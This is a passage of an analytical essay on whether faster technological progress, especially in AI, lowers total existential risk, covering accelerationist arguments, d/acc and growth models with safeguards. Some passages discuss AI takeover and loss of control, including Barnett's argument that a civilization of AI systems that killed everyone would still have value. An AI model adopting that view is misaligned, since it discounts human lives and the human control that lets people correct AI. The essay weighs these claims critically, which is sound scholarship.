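Faster technological progress makes people richer, and richer people spend more on protecting themselves. Accelerationists argue that faster progress will therefore eventually make people safer, if money can buy protection against a technology's harms. Andreessen writes that markets create the wealth that pays for research, welfare programs and defence, and that advanced societies improve their environment while stagnant ones ruin it. His main example of ruin is the Soviet Union, which drained much of the Aral Sea.

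There is good evidence that growth and safety have often increased together. Buterin points to a chart of the past century in which life expectancy rose so much worldwide that both world wars appear only as temporary dips. Better food, sanitation and medicine saved more lives than the wars took.

Wealth helps less when the people who gain it are not the people in danger. Buterin regards climate change as a major exception to the general improvement, and cites a study by the Swiss Re Institute, an insurer's research arm, whose worst case lowers GDP in the poorest countries by as much as 25 percent. In reply to environmental worries, Andreessen says that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago. But the climate responds to total emissions, and the US population has roughly tripled since then.

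Money must also be able to reduce the harms in time. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the general problem as supplying enough safety while science gives people ever more power to improve the world and to damage it. Growth increases both the danger and the money available for safety, and economists have built models to work out when spending on safety outweighs the added danger.

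### More capable technology will supply the cure

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". If he is right, AI may be able to remove the dangers of other technologies, and even its own. The argument that people should therefore build powerful AI soon rests on the assumptions that a system powerful enough to do great harm is also powerful enough to prevent it, that people will be able to direct it to that purpose, and that the cure will come before the harm is irreversible.

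Barnett defends the first assumption by arguing that in almost every story in which AI causes human extinction, the AI is extraordinarily capable. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has described AI systems that quickly develop molecular machines more sophisticated than living cells. Barnett replies that the same machines could just as easily cure ageing or create abundance for billions of people.

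Readers of the essay questioned the phrase "just as easily". One objected that curing ageing is a narrow goal that someone would have to give the system, while destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. Another, David Manheim, said Yudkowsky uses molecular machines as a concrete illustration, not as a premise. Others named disasters that wouldn't require such a capable system, including nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule and an engineered disease. If a moderately capable AI can help someone make a pathogen but can't yet help anyone stop it, there will be a dangerous period between the harm and the cure.

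The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case for superintelligence in 2002, when tiny self-replicating machines were a more common worry than AI. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would shorten the time between the invention of dangerous machines and the invention of defences against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. But Nielsen is also coming to think that people may need superintelligence to develop enough protective technology, and finds this unsettling.

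AI systems already do some research on making AI safer, so they could plausibly help design remedies for AI's harms. But remedies that depend on laws and habits, as many did with the car, would still take years to come into general use, even if AI could design every one in a week.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, criticizes companies for using this argument to raise money. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 partly on the claim that the industry is close to building superintelligence. Maréchal describes the idea behind such claims: superintelligence will solve all of humanity's problems, so building it as fast as possible is a moral duty. Maréchal calls this hype. A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to ask which problem the system is supposed to solve, who will direct it to that problem,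 and by when.

### Delay costs lives

The argument from delay holds that AI will save many lives, and that the people who would die while it is delayed are a reason not to slow it down. This argument doesn't depend on any remedy for AI's harms. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". Barnett makes the case in more detail and without the accusation.

He has in mind benefits for people alive today: faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He concentrates on these because people can't predict the effects of a policy very far ahead. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so he sees no reason to trust claims about the next billion years.

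Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* makes the opposing argument. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain far more than 10²³ human lives if humanity survives and spreads through space. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would then be worth more than saving billions of people by developing technology sooner. People who give this much weight to the distant future are called *longtermists*.

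Barnett answers that Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably carry on, build a civilization and perhaps spread through space. The deaths of eight billion people would be a terrible disaster, but intelligent life would continue. Barnett says that anyone who calls the machines' civilization worthless because they might not be conscious is assuming, without justification, that only biological brains can have moral value. In any case, longtermists would have to show that a delay changes the distant future permanently, rather than just postponing a transfer of control that would have happened anyway.

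In the comments, David Denkenberger replied that a future run by AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by humans, so it matters enormously which one happens. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now might only extend human control for a while. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but said the stakes are still astronomical if there is even a small chance that they won't. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²³ lives amounts to 10¹⁴ expected lives, more than 12,000 times the present population. But this supports delay only if delay makes permanent human control more likely, and nobody can reliably estimate such a tiny change.

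Barnett leaves out the distant future and treats delay as a trade-off. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die during that decade.

With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths. If each year of delay results in 100 million deaths, as Barnett's figure implies, he ought to favor delay only when it removes more than 1.25 percentage points of risk per year. The trade he accepts removes ten points per year and the one he refuses removes a tenth of a point, so both are far from the difficult cases near that threshold.

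His estimate of the lives lost to delay seems too high. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, or roughly 600 million in ten years, so AI could hardly save a billion people in that time. If AI could prevent all of these deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.75 points, and if it could prevent only a third, to 0.25.

Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, gave reasons to expect a lower number. Drugs take at least seven years to get approval, and many people die from smoking, drinking or being overweight even though they know the risks. But slow drug approval doesn't make delaying AI less harmful. If cures arrive seven years after the AI that discovers them, postponing the AI by ten years still postpones the cures by ten. Guthmann's point about habits is better, because AI may never prevent those deaths. He also objected that Barnett can't treat AI's harms as unknowable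 and its benefits as guaranteed.

The size of the danger matters even more, because delay can't remove more risk than there is. Vasco Grilo, a commenter who broadly agrees with Barnett, guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. If he is right, any delay long enough to be useful would lose more lives than it could save. In a 2022 survey that Buterin cites, machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. At 60 million deaths a year, removing all of that risk would justify a delay of about 7 to 13 years. Barnett thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. His second belief rests largely on the claim that technologies become safer through use, so the objections about failures that allow no second attempt apply here too.

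Barnett also says he knows of no case in which general caution about a momentous change clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialized more slowly. Slowing AI would require governments to restrict what people may do, and he thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions. This presumption against restrictions is much easier to defend for inventions that mainly endanger the people who choose to use them.

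### Steering instead of speeding up or slowing down

Several writers share the accelerationists' hopes for technology but don't expect remedies to come without deliberate work. Crawford wants people to start work at the first hint of a problem. He calls his position *solutionism*, as distinct from techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technological solution. But he complains that people tell the history of safety as if engineers caused the problems and activists solved them, when much of the work was technical.

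Crawford also denies that safety and progress trade off, since he counts safety as part of progress. This is partly a matter of definition. A company with a hundred engineers still has to decide how many will work on new features and how many on preventing accidents, even if it counts both as progress. But the definition matters in practice, because a company that accepts it can't claim rapid progress while its products become more dangerous.

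In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed *differential technology development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Buterin built on this with *d/acc*, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters, rapid vaccines and secure phones. If vaccines come quickly enough, governments have less reason to restrict people who might spread a disease. He also objects that many plans for controlling AI depend on giving a small group extreme power, and he wants protection that doesn't.

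In terms of the expected-mitigation standard, d/acc is an attempt to make mitigations more likely and earlier without hastening the harm. This avoids the main weakness of simple acceleration, which may speed up both. It has also attracted people who seldom agree. A podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, said that Buterin's essay might be the only thing that Andreessen and an account campaigning against dangerous AI had both shared approvingly.

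It is often hard, however, to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives several examples. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but it might make a country more willing to strike first. Many people see geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, as a defence against global warming, but Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let individuals change the climate on their own. Even vaccines can help an attacker who vaccinates only his own side. Fireproof building materials are clearly protective, but the policy is supposed to guide decisions about technologies that don't exist yet, for which such judgments are least reliable. Nielsen therefore recommends that diverse groups assess each line of work independently and repeat their assessments as circumstances change.

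Nielsen also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans on the grounds that they can't be fully enforced. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

Barnett raised a different objection in March 2026, in reply to another commenter, Guy Raveh, who had suggested speeding up AI for biology, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, while slowing down language models. Barnett argued that specialized tools would do much less for health than general-purpose systems able to replace human workers in many jobs. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. In his view, general AI systems are dangerous because they are so useful, and no one can remove the danger without making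 them less useful. If he is right, there may be little room to speed up the benefits of AI separately from the dangers. But people can still speed up defences that aren't themselves AI, such as air filters, and his claim doesn't support the idea that the danger will be fixed.

### How the case changed in 2025 and 2026

Buterin moved towards more restraint in *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm. He also proposed a worldwide "soft pause", built into industrial computer hardware, that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Legal liability would let people harmed by AI claim compensation, so AI companies would have a reason to supply remedies. The pause could give people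 more time if a failure seemed likely to allow no second attempt.

Barnett's essay of January 2026 is more favourable to speed, but it too differs from the manifestos of 2022 and 2023. Andreessen had said that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. Barnett agrees, but he names a delay that he would accept and says that whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Critics can therefore dispute his numbers without having to refute a belief that society will adapt.

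In spring 2026 Buterin and Verdon debated each other on a podcast. a16z crypto's show notes, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, describe e/acc as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible, and d/acc as accelerating more carefully so that power doesn't become concentrated and people don't lose control. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026) presents the debate as about whether anyone can or should steer AI, and who will benefit from it. Open-source software and hardware, a prominent topic, could spread power more widely, but developers can't take back what they have published.

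The simpler claims persisted. The investor pitch that Maréchal criticizes and the online campaign that Johnston describes both date from 2026, and neither seems to have involved anything like Barnett's trade-offs.

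## Growth models: when faster progress lowers total risk

The argument that richer societies buy more safety has also been made with an economic model of the worst harm a technology could do, an *existential catastrophe*. This means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Leopold Aschenbrenner posted a first draft of the model online in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019) and later explained the idea for general readers in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress.

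The economist Philip Trammell, who supervised the draft, wrote a new version with Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They concluded that concern for long-term survival "should typically motivate speeding rather than slowing technological development". Their model includes a variable for safeguards, so readers can see how safeguards would have to behave for this conclusion to hold.

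### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

The *hazard rate*, written δ, is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Cumulative risk*, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The probability S that the catastrophe never happens depends only on X:

S = exp(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt.

The chance of survival is about 90 percent if X is 0.1, 37 percent if X is 1, and less than 1 percent if X is 5.

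Even a small hazard rate will eventually end civilization if it never falls. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, civilization has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. It can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. The model covers only catastrophes that people cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural ones have a hazard rate below one in 870,000 a year.

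### Spending less time at each dangerous level

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level includes protective technologies as well as dangerous ones, so people at a given level might know how to engineer a virus and also how to make a vaccine quickly. Technology keeps advancing and passes each level once. One can therefore add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

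X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, and dividing by it gives the time people spend at each level. If the world takes 50 years to cross a range of technologies where the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year, that adds 0.1 to X. Crossing the same range in 25 years adds only 0.05.

Faster progress may still raise the hazard rate for a while, because people reach dangerous levels of technology sooner. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner noted that someone concerned about the short term can therefore have reason to slow technology down, even though faster progress lowers total risk.

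If X is infinite, a temporary burst of speed doesn't change the chance of surviving for good, which is zero either way. But a permanent increase in speed can make survival possible. For example, let the hazard rate be 1/A. If A grows as 1 + t, X is infinite, but if A grows as (1 + t)², X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. Stopping progress fixes the hazard rate at its present level, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might fall, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again.

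The paper acknowledges two limits. This version gives no reason to believe that technology will ever become safer, so anyone who thinks it has become more dangerous over time would be speeding up on what the paper calls "blind hope". The result also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up equally. If engineers work twice as fast, legislators have to as well, and the history of the seat belt gives little reason to expect that.

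### Safeguards that keep to their own calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster progress can make catastrophe certain. Let the hazard rate be A·x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as safety policies and tools improve. Suppose x = (1 + t)^−2 however quickly technology advances, and A = (1 + t)^k, so a higher k means faster progress. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2). Summed over all time, it gives a total hazard X of 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, X is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

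With slower progress (k = 0.5), X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 percent. With faster progress (k = 1.5), X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The hazard rate falls in both cases, but much more slowly when progress is faster. At t = 99, it is 0.001 with slower progress and 0.1 with faster progress.

Changing one assumption reverses the result. Suppose the safeguards depend on technology instead of time, with x = A^−4. At k = 0.5 nothing changes, because A^−4 then equals (1 + t)^−2. But if technology advances faster, the safeguards now advance faster too.

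| Speed of progress | Survival if safeguards follow the calendar | Survival if safeguards follow technology |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 37% | 0% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Fast (k = 1.5) | 0% | 75% |

Someone who believes the self-remedy claim expects the right-hand column, and someone who thinks institutions set the pace of safety expects the middle one. At k = 0.5 the two worlds have the same history, year by year, so a long record of technology and safety improving together can't settle which world we live in. To find out, we would need to know what happened to safeguards when technology sped up or slowed down.

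Real safeguards probably depend on both time and technology. Let x = (1 + t)^−a · A^−b, where b measures how strongly safeguards respond to technology. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^−a · A^(1−b), and faster progress lowers it only if b is greater than 1, meaning that each 1 percent advance in technology must produce safeguards that cut x by more than 1 percent. If b is 0.5, harms do lead to remedies, as accelerationists say, but faster progress still raises total risk.

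### A planner who can afford caution

To see whether safeguards might respond strongly enough, Trammell and Aschenbrenner introduce a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who sets policy for everyone. Technology A now also determines how much people could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of this possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

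δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the scale. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the danger if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice of consumption lowers it. The authors assume that β is larger than α, so the hazard rate would fall if people kept their consumption at its present level and spent all further growth on safety. If β were no larger than α, the hazard rate would not fall even then, and people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

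When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the future they could lose is worth less than it will be later. The planner therefore gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner starts giving up consumption for safety and the hazard rate eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

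Permanent survival is possible only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is greater than 1. If γ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if γ is 1.5, it is worth about 35 percent as much. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do anyone. A very rich society gains almost nothing by consuming more but could still lose its whole future, so the planner accepts less and less danger. When γ is 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep X finite, and when γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. The paper uses 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

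Many accelerationists would dislike the policy that such a planner chooses. With the parameters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the share of possible consumption that people enjoy eventually halves about every 58 years. Their consumption still grows, but by only 0.8 percent a year, while technology advances by 2 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that speed helps largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They add that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing strict regulation at any date, and that their paper doesn't support this view.

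### What a ten-year leap forward would do

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is 2024. The authors chose the parameters so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year in year 75 and starts to fall around year 100. The economist Nicholas Stern used the 0.1 percent figure in 2007. From year 75 onwards, the chance of surviving for good is about 65 percent. The simulation is an illustration, not a forecast, since the authors chose several of the numbers to make the curve easy to see.

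They then let technology jump forward ten years in year 75. The world skips a decade in which the hazard rate would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year, so X falls by 0.011 and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain depends on policy jumping forward along with technology. Suppose instead that x follows the same schedule as it would without the leap. Technology would be 22 percent more advanced in every later year, and since α is 1 in the simulation, the hazard rate would also be 22 percent higher. This would raise X from 0.43 to 0.53 and lower the chance of survival from 65 to about 59 percent. The loss of six points is more than eight times the gain.

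Safeguards that stay ten years behind forever are an extreme case. If the planner did nothing until year 100, as in the original simulation, but then immediately adopted the stricter policy that suits the more advanced technology, the leap would still slightly raise the chance of survival. Most of the harm comes from a delay in safeguards that people never make up.

### Dangerous states and dangerous steps

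The danger discussed so far comes from possessing a technology. Bostrom distinguished this *state risk* from *transition risk*, or step risk, which comes from moving to a new state. The EA Forum's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. The longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely they are to be hit by one. Stocks of nuclear weapons also create a state risk. Switching on a new kind of AI system for the first time, without knowing what it will do, is a transition risk.

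Faster progress reduces state risk because people spend less time exposed to it, but it doesn't necessarily reduce transition risk, because people take the same steps at any speed. The economist Charles Jones compared this kind of progress to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger six times in an hour is no safer than pulling it six times in a day.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, the total risk from the transition stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, because experiments are harder to control when many run at once, the total rises by 41 percent. If ζ is 0.5, it falls by 29 percent.

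Acceleration looks better again when a planner can spend on safety. Once the planner has begun to do so, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. This generous limit assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works that way, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. The authors say that their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of the subject. Before the planner starts spending on safety, the limit is only 1, and in their simulation the planner has still not started today. They consider this late start unappealing and show that small changes to the model would remove it.

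Estimates of how much of today's danger comes from states and how much from steps are guesses. In the comments on leopold's post, riceissa expected the hazard rate to drop steeply if growth stopped, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of a man-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 19 percent, and riceissa thought that without growth it might be between 0.3 and 4 percent. Trammell answered that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that don't exist yet. Trammell guessed that if the present hazard rate is 1 percent a century, most of it comes from things like existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate, so stopping growth might cut it only to 0.8 percent.

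If Trammell's guess is right, permanent stagnation would eventually be fatal, but only over a very long time. At 0.8 percent a century, a civilization that stopped advancing would have a 92 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years. A ten-year pause would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe at that rate, and about one point at the simulation's much higher rate. The pause would lower total risk if it reduced later risk by more than it added, though people might still reject it because new medicine could have saved lives in the meantime.

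### How the 2025 revision narrowed the claim

In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that the supposed conflict between progress and survival was usually an illusion. Their revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, published on December 23, 2025, has a more careful conclusion (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025). They now ask which rate of technological growth minimizes cumulative risk. They expect this rate to be positive in most cases and think it could easily be high. Faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk until it reaches that rate, and only after that do people have to choose between more consumption and less risk.

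A passage from the revision that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, explains why the safest growth rate can be finite. If doubling the number of experiments more than doubles the danger per year, faster growth increases transition risk while reducing state risk. The two effects balance at some speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose that crossing a certain range of technologies at today's speed adds 0.04 to X through state risk and 0.01 through transition risk. Let g be the speed as a multiple of today's, and let ζ be 2. Then

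X = 0.04/g + 0.01g.

Total risk is 0.05 at today's speed. It falls to its minimum of 0.04 at twice that speed, returns to 0.05 at four times and reaches 0.085 at eight times. If the two contributions are swapped, with 0.01 from states and 0.04 from steps, the safest speed is half of today's.

The revision therefore gives good grounds for rejecting permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that people should go faster than they do now. Some readers have drawn that stronger conclusion. 2PM concluded that people outrun risk rather than eliminate it by waiting. A year earlier, after the 2024 version, Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* had told policymakers that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The revised model supports such advice only if AI is now developing more slowly than the safest rate. A temporary pause or a slower pace is compatible with continued progress in the long run.

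### Using the extra time for safety research

In these models, going slowly mostly means waiting, but people could also use the time to make the next steps safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that can do this. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its AI models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Slowing down alone adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of each step unchanged, but knowledge from safety research lowers both kinds of risk for every later AI model.

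Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, 18 months pass between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. The chance of permanently losing control of AI during that time is 75 percent. In one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, up to a year late. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can keep to that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving more for safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

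The result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan's main estimate is that the danger halves every 2.9 months when all computing power goes into safety research. A regulator can keep the risk of catastrophe to around 1 percent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan estimates. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only prolongs exposure to the danger. Gan's model also omits the behaviour of rival developers.

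Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, compares two older growth models with a similar choice, in which inventors can work either on ordinary technology or on safety. In Jones's model, growth does no harm in itself, but it uses inventors who would do more good working on safety. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a larger economy is more dangerous from year to year, but speeding up growth can still be right because it brings a safer world sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines and discouraging the engineering of viruses may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the general pace of research.

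### A planner the world doesn't have

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in 2020 that the original model assumes a coordination the world lacks, in which all of humanity chooses safety policy together by weighing consumption against danger. He argued that a world able to choose this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would not want to spend money on war. It would have prepared well enough after the SARS outbreak to stop COVID-19 early, and it would spend far more on research into renewable energy and AI safety.

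Part of Shulman's explanation is that those who pay for safety receive little of the benefit. Even the largest country has only a small fraction of the world's people, and politicians care more about their term in office than about a catastrophe that might come after it. Suppose the model's planner always counts only 4 percent of what a catastrophe would destroy, as a country with 4 percent of the world's population might. With the simulation's parameters, the long-run hazard rate would be about 13 times as high as under the ideal planner. But it would still fall by the same percentage each year, X would still be finite, and faster progress would still reduce state risk.

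Conflict is a more serious problem for the model. Shulman pointed out that a country that fears conquest will spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is, so wealth no longer leads to caution. If x stops falling while technology advances, the hazard rate rises without limit. A catastrophe is then certain at any speed, and going faster only brings it sooner. If treaties and habits of cooperation do improve, but at a pace that doesn't depend on technological progress, going faster can destroy a chance of survival that a slower world would have had, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

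The Australian politician Andrew Leigh raised a similar worry in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He suggested that modern economies may be systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards to control them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede much of this. They write that if policy isn't optimal, speed may help less or even do harm, and they cite later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley which argues that policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They still think the burden of proof is on those who want to slow down, because a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of societies becoming rich and cautious sooner. Aschenbrenner had offered another reason in 2019: extra spending on safety might have only a temporary effect, whereas even one year of slightly faster growth makes people permanently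 richer, and so permanently more willing to pay for safety.

These replies work well against the complaint that governments are slow or short-sighted, as long as governments eventually catch up. They work less well against Shulman's point about conflict, because rivalry between great powers has been severe and lasting. Trammell suggested in 2019 extending the model to countries that decide separately. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique he contributed to, found some of the common objections to the 2020 version weak but others strong enough that the paper shouldn't change anyone's views much.

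### Whether the dangerous period will end

Speed can improve the chance of survival only if the danger is temporary. Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period when it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent this. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people assert this claim much more often than they defend it.

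The Kuznets curve is one of the few arguments for a time of perils, and Thorstad examined the 2020 version. According to Harris (2023) in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, this version is flawed because it ties risk to how much people consume, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. A rich society can cut pollution by making fewer polluting goods, but buying less doesn't protect people from a small group that can build a deadly virus.

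Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model avoids the criticism. In it, technology itself raises the hazard rate unless policy gets stricter, and the danger falls only because the planner gives up a growing share of possible consumption for safety. This answers Thorstad's original objection but leaves doubt about the assumption that β is larger than α, which means that giving up some consumption will always provide enough protection to outpace new dangers. They adopt this assumption partly because survival would otherwise require giving up consumption altogether. That is a good reason to study worlds where the assumption holds, but it isn't evidence that it holds in ours.

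If the danger never ends, faster progress can shorten civilization's expected life even though the chance of surviving forever is zero either way. Suppose civilization could stop at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year or advance quickly to a level where the rate stays at 1 percent. Both paths end in catastrophe, but the first lasts 1,000 years on average and the second about 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten life expectancy in this way when γ is below 1. On the forum, Benjamin Todd asked whether the expected number of lives might matter more than the chance of lasting forever. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity survives for a very long time are so much more valuable that they should dominate the decision, but he wanted to think more about cases where catastrophe is inevitable and still far off.

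### When AI might do the planning

The curve also takes a long time to turn down. The commenter riceissa pointed out that the graphs in the first draft cover hundreds of years, and that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred. Many people expect the decisive events in AI to happen within that time. Alex Holness-Tofts, who helped with research on the draft, defended the model as describing general tendencies and leaving out the details of AI, but agreed that if advanced AI comes within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never arrive. AI might well raise the growth rate, which would shorten the whole curve, but the planner would then have to become cautious just as quickly.

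Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens if the planner is an AI. They accept that people who notice a growing extinction risk will normally put more effort into safety, unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it. They also expect a sufficiently capable AI to take the risk into account when it decides how much to produce. But developers might permanently set the AI's values before anyone realizes that rising consumption increases the danger. The AI could then underestimate the risk and never adopt the safeguards, however rich the world became.

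In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical scenarios, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same small amount to the hazard rate. But if consumption grows by a steady percentage, the hazard rate rises by the same amount every year, X is infinite, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The planner in their model avoids this by changing policy as the danger grows, which an AI with fixed and mistaken values would not do.

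## Models of learning, irreversible harm and competition

The growth models describe how the speed of progress affects cumulative risk when a planner already knows how dangerous each level of technology is. But often nobody knows whether a technology is harmful until many people are using it, and by then the harm may be permanent. Economists who have modelled this problem disagree about whether it is a reason to adopt AI slowly or quickly.

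### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his conclusion that once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

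Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time these were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge concluded that people should prefer *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If carmakers in 1908 couldn't foresee smog, they couldn't estimate the cost of monitoring it either. But Croy also thinks that ignorance is seldom complete. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. He would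 make sure that some of the designs under development are easy to correct, but he wouldn't require it of all of them.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to value delaying a commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model as a choice between developing a piece of land in the first of two periods and leaving it alone until the second. Development is irreversible, and people learn its true value at the start of the second period.

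Suppose that development brings 10 in the first period. In the second it is equally likely to bring a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, compared with leaving the land alone. These average to a gain of 10, so developing now has an expected value of 20. Someone who forgot that they would learn more would expect only 10 from waiting, and would develop now. But a person who waits can develop the land if the news is good and leave it alone if the news is bad. That is worth half of 60, or 30, so waiting is better.

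The extra 20 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It makes acting now harder to justify, but going ahead would still be right if development brought more than 20 in the first period.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision is valuable only if people learn something by waiting and can still choose afterwards. The best choice changes if people can undo the development at no cost, or if they can learn its value only by developing.

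| | People learn by waiting | People learn only by developing |
|---|---|---|
| Development is irreversible | Develop now 20, wait 30 | Develop now 20, wait 10 |
| People can undo it | Develop now 40, wait 30 | Develop now 40, wait 10 |

Waiting is better in only one of the four cases. Barnett's argument about learning from use places AI in the right-hand column.

### Why a faster technology may call for slower adoption

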